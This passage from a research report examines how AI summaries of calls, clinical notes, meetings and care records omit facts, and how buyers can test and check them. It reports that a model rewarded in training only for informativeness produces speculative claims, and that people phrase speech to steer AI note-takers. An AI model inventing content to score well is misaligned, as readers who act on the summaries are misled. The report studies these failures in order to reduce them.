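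There is firmer evidence that some models describe men's and women's care needs differently. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used descriptions of 617 older people in London from social workers' case notes, not from transcripts of conversations. Llama 3 swapped the gender in each description, and software checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and, apart from gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings.

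Gemma's summaries showed significant gender differences, while Llama 3's did not. In one pair of Gemma's summaries, the man's version said he was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Another pair described the man as having a complex medical history and the woman as living alone in a town house.

The average differences were much smaller than in these examples. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Words about physical health were about 5% more common in the men's summaries, and words about mental health about 8% more common. Gemma often opened women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs"), which left less room for the needs themselves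 when the length was limited.

Rickman also tested whether Gemma had invented conditions for the men instead of omitting them for the women. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 mentions of a condition absent from the source, so the differences came mainly from omission.

The effect on people's care is still conjecture. Managers use these records to judge how urgent a case is and how much help someone needs, so a woman whose summary understates her illness could wait longer or receive less. A social worker who meets her may correct that impression, but Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect a visit to remove it completely. Both newer models in the study, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, were small and dated from 2024. Their results differed, which shows why an organisation needs to test the model it uses.

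### Do summaries change what people decide?

The clearest experiment on decisions comes from shopping. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, published a later version of the study of news interviews and product reviews described earlier. It includes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*

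The difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%, though the paper describes it as people being 32% more likely to buy. More importantly, the researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the first version of the study, Alessa and colleagues found that models turned a negative review into a positive summary in only about 2% of cases. If only those summaries affected buying, and each raised the rate by 32 points, the average increase across all summaries would be about 0.6 points. Milder changes probably have some effect too, but the experiment didn't measure it.

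The result also covers more than omission, because a summary can become positive by dropping a complaint or softening it. Most of the models were small, and the largest, Gemma 3 27B, has long had stronger successors. The experiment still shows that readers can act on a changed sentiment without any warning that it has changed.

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, a slide presentation, examines real purchases from a dealer, using 427,368 observations of customers who saw different summaries of reviews. Customers who saw only positive points were slightly more likely to book an appointment than the comparison group, who apparently saw both positive and negative points, but they were not significantly more likely to buy. This may be because the appointment gave them a chance to learn what the summary had left out.

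That explanation would matter for conversation summaries too. A bank employee will soon learn that the customer refused the $200 if they call her back, but not if they close the case from the file. No study in this area seems to have tested such decisions. A researcher could give bank staff the summary with or without the refusal, offer half of them the transcript, and ask what they would do next. The experiment would show how much the omission changes their decisions and how many of them open the transcript when they can.

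### How small omissions add up

Omissions can also affect people who never read an individual summary. Companies combine summaries of thousands of calls into dashboards that show why customers call and how often staff solve their problems. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in these totals, but an omitted refusal makes the count of refusals too low unless another summary invents one.

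Suppose 20% of one agent's customers refuse an offer, compared with 10% of another's. If summaries leave out half of each agent's refusals, a dashboard based on them will show 10% and 5%. It will understate both refusal rates and halve the difference between the agents, even though the omission rate is the same for both.

Summaries of hotel reviews can shrink differences in this way. In *Soft Deception by Design*, another slide presentation, AI summaries raised the sentiment score by up to 0.4 for bad hotels but by 0.2 for good ones, so bad hotels looked closer to good ones than their guests' reviews suggested. Call centres may not show the same pattern, particularly since the call summaries in BlindSpot had too much negative sentiment.

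Rare omissions can lower an individual agent's score. Suppose an agent reads out a required statement on every call and summaries omit it 10% of the time (an invented figure). If a supervisor checks 20 summaries, there is an 88% chance that at least one will lack the statement. A supervisor who treats that as a violation without listening to the call will blame the agent for the model's omission. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues fear this kind of unfair evaluation but report no case of it.

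Summarising a summary can lose more facts. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 included about 81% of the key facts from meetings. If a monthly report summarised those summaries and again kept 81%, only about 65% of the original facts would remain. The real figure could be higher, because facts prominent enough to be included once may be more likely to be included again. It could also be lower, because a monthly report is usually much shorter than the combined summaries it draws on. A model that sees only the first summaries can't restore the facts they left out.

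*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that interpreting errors in simulated medical visits passed into the clinical notes written by AI scribes. The interpretation contained 20 errors, nine of them omissions. One commercial scribe carried six of the omissions into its note, and another carried seven. One omission was a patient's remark about not hearing well.

Errors in interpreting patients' speech reached the notes much more often than errors in interpreting clinicians' speech. One scribe program reproduced eight of ten errors for patients and three of ten for clinicians, while the other reproduced all ten for patients and two of ten for clinicians. The software may have relied on the clinicians' original words, which it could process without the interpreter. With only 20 errors, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between patients and clinicians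 is large. If the interpreter left out something the patient said, the doctor who reviews the note can't add it from memory, because she never heard it in a language she understood.

### Speaking for the note-taker

People who know that software will write the minutes may change how they talk. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call this "AI summarization optimization", by analogy with search engine optimisation, which means designing web pages to rank higher in search results. They expect participants to use phrases such as "key takeaway" and "action item", which match the headings in many automatic summaries. Participants might also repeat their points, speak early and contrast what matters with what doesn't. In one of their examples, a manager tells a meeting that what matters is "the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun".

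Colleagues in the room can disagree with that manager, but someone who reads the minutes later may learn only about the efficiency gains. Evron and Schneier worry that organisations will treat such minutes as impartial evidence of what happened. They argue that people could exploit known weaknesses in summarisers, but they don't measure how many people do this or how well it works. Some of the advice would also depend on the model. Speaking early should help more with Claude Sonnet 4, which strongly favoured the first speakers in parliamentary debates, than with GPT-5.

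Researchers could easily test the effect of these phrases by taking the transcript of a real meeting, putting "the key takeaway is" before a minor remark, and seeing how often the remark then appears in the summary. They would also need to check what the summary left out to make room for it, because those omissions harm the other participants.

Rowe (2026), in *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics*, recalls realising that whoever took and circulated the notes controlled the account of a meeting. In his view, AI note-takers automate this power and make it harder to see. When a person takes the minutes, participants at least know whose judgement shaped them and whom to ask for a correction, whereas a manager who says "key takeaway" at the right moment can influence an AI's minutes without anyone having given him that role.

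People can also protect themselves by speaking for the record. The bank customer could say, "Please note that I'm refusing the $200," which might make a model less likely to leave out the refusal. But this helps only people who know that software will summarise the conversation, understand what it tends to omit and can phrase their point to suit. A distressed customer, or a patient who speaks through an interpreter, is less likely to do this than an experienced manager.

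There is even less evidence on how AI minutes affect workplace decisions than on the effects of AI clinical notes. Tests of meeting summaries show that they can omit facts or assign a task to the wrong person, but the tests don't measure whether a team later misses a deadline or forgets an objection. Participants who read the minutes soon after the meeting can correct them, but an absent colleague can't and may have no other account of what was said.

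### Who has to check?

Clinicians are usually responsible for the clinical notes they finalise, but *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* explains that they often lack the time and training to check facts and may trust the software too much. There are no established standards for audit trails, which would show how a note was produced. If nobody keeps the recording or transcript, a later reader who suspects an omission has nothing to compare the note with.

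Social workers are in a similar position. Information for Practice reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute's study found them fully accountable for their use of AI tools, even though they lack training and guidance. A council can then say that a human reviews every note, even if one social worker reads each line and another only glances at it.

Regulation does not necessarily fill the gap. Preston and colleagues note that software of this kind typically doesn't count as a medical device under UK rules. The National Health Service has a registry of suppliers, but the 24 companies on it certified themselves. Some clinicians also adopt the tools without their organisation's oversight.

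Telling professionals to be careful is unlikely to be enough. Preston and colleagues cite research from several industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability reliably prevents people from relying too much on automation. They recommend that organisations plan the review as a task in its own right, deciding when it happens, how long staff have for it, what information they can use and how they resolve conflicts between the note and other records. But a hospital that introduces a scribe to save time may be reluctant to spend some of the time saved on checking.

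The recommendations are based on an argument about how people work, not a trial that compared ways of checking, so it is unclear how many more omissions people would catch if they spent more time checking. It also matters who checks, since a doctor may approve a note that omits something the patient considered important.

Researchers at the University of Oxford plan to include patients in that judgement. They will compare general practitioners' notes with those written by AI scribes, while groups of doctors and patients review the recordings and discuss the differences. The team then intends to write guidance with these groups on using the tools.

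## What reduces these omissions?

A better instruction is the easiest remedy to apply, because it needs no new software. After measuring the biases of 20 models, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues wrote a page of corrections and had nine of the models summarise calls again. They told the models to keep a balance between customer and agent, include details from the later parts of the call, and give events in the order they happened. They also listed specific things to include, such as dates, case numbers, amounts of money, identity checks and the agent's clarifying questions.

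Coverage rose for all nine models, and the fidelity gap shrank for eight. The last column, calculated from the published compression factors, compares the length of the new summaries with that of the old ones.

| Model | Coverage (percentage points) | Fidelity gap | Length compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9 | −0.047 | 2.4 times |
| Nova Pro | +5.0 | −0.034 | 2.7 times |
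| Llama 4 Maverick | +4.3 | −0.036 | 2.4 times |
| Nova Lite | +3.7 | −0.027 | 2.3 times |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +2.7 | −0.032 | 1.4 times |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.7 | −0.022 | 3.1 times |
| GPT-4.1 | +2.5 | −0.019 | Same |
| o4-mini | +2.1 | +0.003 | 0.6 times |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +1.5 | −0.019 | Same |

These rows give an average coverage gain of 3.4 points, although the researchers report 3.59.

Longer summaries probably explain part of the gain. The five models whose summaries more than doubled in length gained 4.3 points on average, while the two GPT-4.1 models, whose summaries stayed the same length, gained 2.0. The checklist alone may therefore add about two points. This is a rough estimate, because the models differ in other ways and the researchers didn't test a plain request for a longer summary.

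The smaller fidelity gaps are even weaker evidence for the checklist. By the earlier estimate, chance alone produces a position gap of about 0.16 in a summary of 25 claims and 0.11 in one of 50. Doubling a summary's length could therefore lower the gap by 0.05, as much as the largest average improvement in the table, even if what the model tends to include stayed the same. Only the GPT-4.1 models' reduction of 0.019 is free of this problem.

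The reported decrease in the length of o4-mini's summaries after correction is doubtful. In the only published pair, the corrected version is clearly longer than the original.

GPT-4o, which graded the summaries, gave all nine models lower scores than before. The drop was smallest for the two GPT-4.1 models (0.07 and 0.08 on the five-point scale) and reached 0.51 for Llama 3.2 3B, whose summaries grew the most. On the bank call, the checklist would require the identity check, the closing and any expressions of empathy, none of which the next agent needs. It has no item for offers the customer turned down or how soon she needed something.

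The sample call about the locked account shows the effect of that gap in the checklist. o4-mini's corrected summary records that the customer was panicking and asked how long the update would take, but omits that she needed her money soon. Claude Sonnet 4's corrected summary includes that detail, as its first summary did.

### Why a general appeal achieves less

In the parliamentary study, Cunningham and colleagues tried a much shorter instruction: "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary." It had no significant effect on speaking-order bias in any of the five models. For GPT-5, the published coefficients imply that fidelity to the first speaker fell from 0.50 to 0.32, and to a speaker halfway through from 0.42 to 0.28. The researchers don't explain this drop, but GPT-5 may have given every speaker a similarly short, uninformative mention.

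A specific checklist may work better than an instruction to give speakers equal attention, because each item gives the model something to look for in the transcript, such as a case number. To cover 25 speakers equally, the model has to keep track of how much it has written about each of them. It also has to do this while drawing too little on the middle of the debate, which is the fault the instruction was meant to correct.

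The two studies also use different measures. In BlindSpot, a summary gains coverage by mentioning one date, whereas in the other study a speaker's fidelity score rises only if the summary conveys a good part of the speech. The checklist might have looked less effective by the second measure. An instruction that named all 25 speakers and required an entry for each would be a fairer comparison, but neither team tried one.

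### Summarising in stages

Cunningham and colleagues had more success when they divided the work into stages. In both of their methods, the model first summarises each speech separately, with two or three quotations, under fixed headings for the issues, the speaker's position, the arguments and the proposals. In the one-level method, it then combines these summaries into a summary of the debate. In the two-level method, it writes an intermediate summary for each of the four headings across all the speeches, then combines those four.

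The table shows the predicted fidelity for the first speaker, a speaker halfway through and the last speaker, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Model | Whole debate at once | One-level | Two-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
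| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

The two-level method reduced the neglect of speakers in the middle of the debate for every model, but it often lowered fidelity for early speakers. Average fidelity over the whole debate still rose from about 0.23 to 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4. It barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.21 to 0.22), so losses for the first speakers mostly offset the gains for the rest.

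The one-level method made Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favour the end of the debate even more. This may be because the model still has to combine about 25 short summaries, listed in speaking order, and can favour the end of that list too. But for GPT-5, the one-level method gave the best results at the midpoint and the end. An organisation would have to test which version suits its model.

Staging also takes more requests to the model. For a debate of 25 speeches, the two-level method needs about 30 instead of one. The gains may also be smaller than they look, because the headings in the staged method are the same four things that the scoring model had to reconstruct for each speaker. Using those headings could raise every speaker's score, but it wouldn't explain why speakers in the middle gained more than those at the beginning.

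The other disparities remained. Speakers of less common languages still had lower scores, and the difference between parties in Phi-4's summaries appeared only with staging.

It is unclear whether staging would help with phone calls. Cunningham and colleagues cite the earlier study by Ravaut's team, in which staged summarising improved summaries of scientific papers but worsened those of every other kind of text tested. Calls also lack the natural divisions that speeches give a debate. If software cut the bank call after turn 5, one piece would end with an offer of $200 and the next would begin with a customer demanding $480. At NatWest, Gupta and colleagues try to avoid such cuts by splitting very long transcripts where the subject changes, but they don't report whether this reduces omissions.

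A related method first extracts facts from a meeting, then has the model write the summary from them. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) reports that this lowered GPT-4o's omission rating (lower is better) from 3 to 1 on one collection of meetings and from 4 to 1 on another. Every summary in the second collection apparently received the same rating, so the scale may be too coarse to register smaller omissions.

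### Checking the finished summary

A second pass can look for what the first one left out. In 2022, Zou and colleagues showed that models wrote clearly better summaries when they received a list of the turns they had omitted. The researchers identified those turns by comparison with a human summary. A company doesn't have a human summary of a new call, so it would need another way to find the omissions.

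Instructions alone do little to make a checker catch omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested three versions of a production checker for clinical notes. The original, which was instructed that omissions were not errors, flagged 16% of the notes that had an omission. Removing that rule lowered the figure to 13%, and an explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 26%, but each version also flagged 12% of the correct notes.

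The two fact-by-fact checks described earlier did better. One uses a series of separate requests, and the other uses a single long prompt. The single prompt worked only when the model could reason before answering. An automatic search for better prompts had produced the same procedure, but without letting the model reason first. The separate requests cost about ten times as much per note, but their warnings include the missing fact and how serious it is.

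Suppose a clinic has 100 notes, 20 of which lack an important fact. At the published rates, the two methods would perform like this:

| Method | Faulty notes flagged | Faulty notes missed | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| Single long prompt | 7 | 13 | 5 |

A checker like this is a useful extra safeguard, but it would be dangerous to treat a note as complete because the checker raised no warning. The researchers also found that thresholds set on their test notes didn't carry over to notes from commercial scribes, so buyers would have to recalibrate the checker on their own notes.

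Detectors can also reduce how much a person has to read. Lin and colleagues trained one on clinicians' past summaries to flag sentences in the patient's record that a summary may have left out. It found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one doctor considered meaningful. Some of its warnings are false alarms, but checking them is quicker than reading the whole record. A bank could train a similar detector on old call notes if those notes recorded refusals.

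*COVERAGE-TRACE* tests a method that looks less ready for use. The method changes a fact in the transcript and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. In a test on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed by one omission, it ranked a summary with the omission as more suspicious than one without it 76% to 83% of the time, depending on which of four models was used. Chance is 50%, and the best method that only compared texts reached 64%.

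However, the summary's probability also changed when the researchers only reworded the fact. After they subtracted that effect, the scores fell to about 0.6. The method also requires the probability of each word, which many commercial services don't provide. The test used passages of at most 3,500 characters, a small part of a 37-minute call.

### Showing readers where to look

Software can also help readers check a summary against its source. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) linked phrases in summaries of medical notes to the passages they came from. Pointing at a phrase highlights the passage. In a test with 20 people, the links raised the share of correct answers from 12.5% to 70% when GPT-4's summary contained invented or unsupported content. With summaries that experts had corrected, the increase from 75% to 90% was not statistically significant.

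The test didn't cover omissions, and ordinary links can't reveal them, because an omitted fact has no phrase in the summary to link. But the software can also highlight every source passage the summary used when the reader holds down a key, so anything left unhighlighted is missing from the summary. On the ten-turn bank call, the customer's refusal would stand out as an unhighlighted turn between two highlighted ones. In a call of 317 turns, most turns would be unhighlighted, and the reader would have little idea which of them mattered.

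A list of missing facts is more practical for long transcripts. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for records of sworn testimony, which average about 3,760 lines in its collection. One model extracts key facts with page and line numbers, and another marks each as present, partly present or missing in the summary. The lawyer can click on a missing fact, read the testimony and decide whether to add it.

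On the bank call, such a list might contain "Customer refused the $200 refund (turn 6): missing". That would solve the reader's problem, unless the model that extracted the facts also overlooked the refusal. The prototype was published without a test of whether it helps lawyers find more omissions, and it uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which have long been superseded.

### Fixed fields

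A company can give information it needs its own field in the summary, rather than relying on the model to include it. NatWest's summaries have six fixed themes, and Gupta and colleagues track how often each appears, so they can notice when one is missing from many summaries. The bank also allows longer summaries for longer calls, from 100–150 words for calls of up to 15 minutes to 600–750 words for calls of more than an hour. This should reduce omissions caused by a tight limit.

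Fields also create problems. During NatWest's pilot, some summaries contained the line "No Financial Information Present" although the expected content was there, mostly when nobody had mentioned an exact sum. An empty field can mislead readers more than a plain omission, because it appears to confirm that the subject never came up. Very short calls also led to more invented content, so the bank stopped summarising calls that lasted under three minutes or had fewer than 50 words.

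NatWest has no field for deadlines or refused offers, and no one seems to have tested either in call summaries. Both are still worth trying, because a field replaces a vague request for completeness with a specific question, such as whether the customer accepted, refused or did not respond.

### Training models to be more complete

Developers could also reward models for completeness during training. *MaxIM* (2026) trains a model to update a summary as new text arrives, with rewards that include one for how much useful information the summary contains and one for consistency. When the researchers removed the consistency reward, contradictions in summaries of chatbot conversations rose from 4.27% to 6.48%. According to the paper, this is because rewarding information alone encourages speculative claims.

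In a call summary, a model strongly rewarded in training for reporting how each offer ended might invent an outcome instead of omitting it. For example, it might write that the customer accepted the $200 when the transcript doesn't show whether they did. Anyone who trains a model this way therefore has to measure both omissions and inventions.

### A procedure for buyers and readers

No single remedy is reliable enough to use alone, but several are cheap to combine. A bank that wants to buy a call summariser could proceed as follows:

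1. **Name the reader.** Decide who will use the summary and what they will do with it. The next agent on a fraud case needs to know what the customer asked for and how soon, what she refused, what the bank promised and whether she has called before.
2. **Turn those needs into fields.** Require an entry or "not mentioned" for each, with the number of the turn it came from.
3. **Plant facts and count the losses.** Insert a refusal into real transcripts, sometimes early and sometimes late, and check whether it reaches the summary. If the summaries keep all 60 of 60 planted refusals, the true loss rate is probably below 5%. Do the same with offers, to see whether the model loses more of what customers say than of what agents say.
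4. **Add a fact-by-fact check** for serious cases, and have it name what is missing.
5. **Keep the transcript** within the reader's reach, and repeat the planted-fact test whenever the supplier changes the model. NatWest keeps a fixed set of conversations for comparing new versions.

Buyers should count errors themselves because suppliers' error rates depend heavily on who counts. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 565 notes written by three commercial scribes and found an omission in 15.4% of them and some kind of error in 31.3%. When they re-examined a sample, the reviewing model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had an error, so a supplier that advertises a low rate should explain what it counted.

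With the fields from step 2, the summary of the bank call could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Customer reports $480 charge as fraud | 2 |
| Request and urgency | Cancel the card "right now" (done) | 2, 9 |
| Earlier contact | Third call about the charge | 4 |
| Offers and answers | Agent offered $200; customer refused, wants full $480 | 5, 6 |
| Promises and next steps | Agent opened dispute (ten working days), ordered new card | 7, 9 |

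The entries contain 34 words, the same number as the original summary. They have room for the refusal, the earlier calls and the urgency because they omit the identity check and the thanks.

A reader still has to decide when to trust such a record. An employee who only wants to know whether the old card works can rely on the entry. The employee should open turns 5 and 6, which takes a few seconds, before refunding only $280, closing the case or telling the customer what she agreed to. If a decision depends on a field that reads "not mentioned", searching the transcript for "refund" or "$200" is safer than relying on the field. If the bank hasn't kept the transcript, the employee can call the customer.
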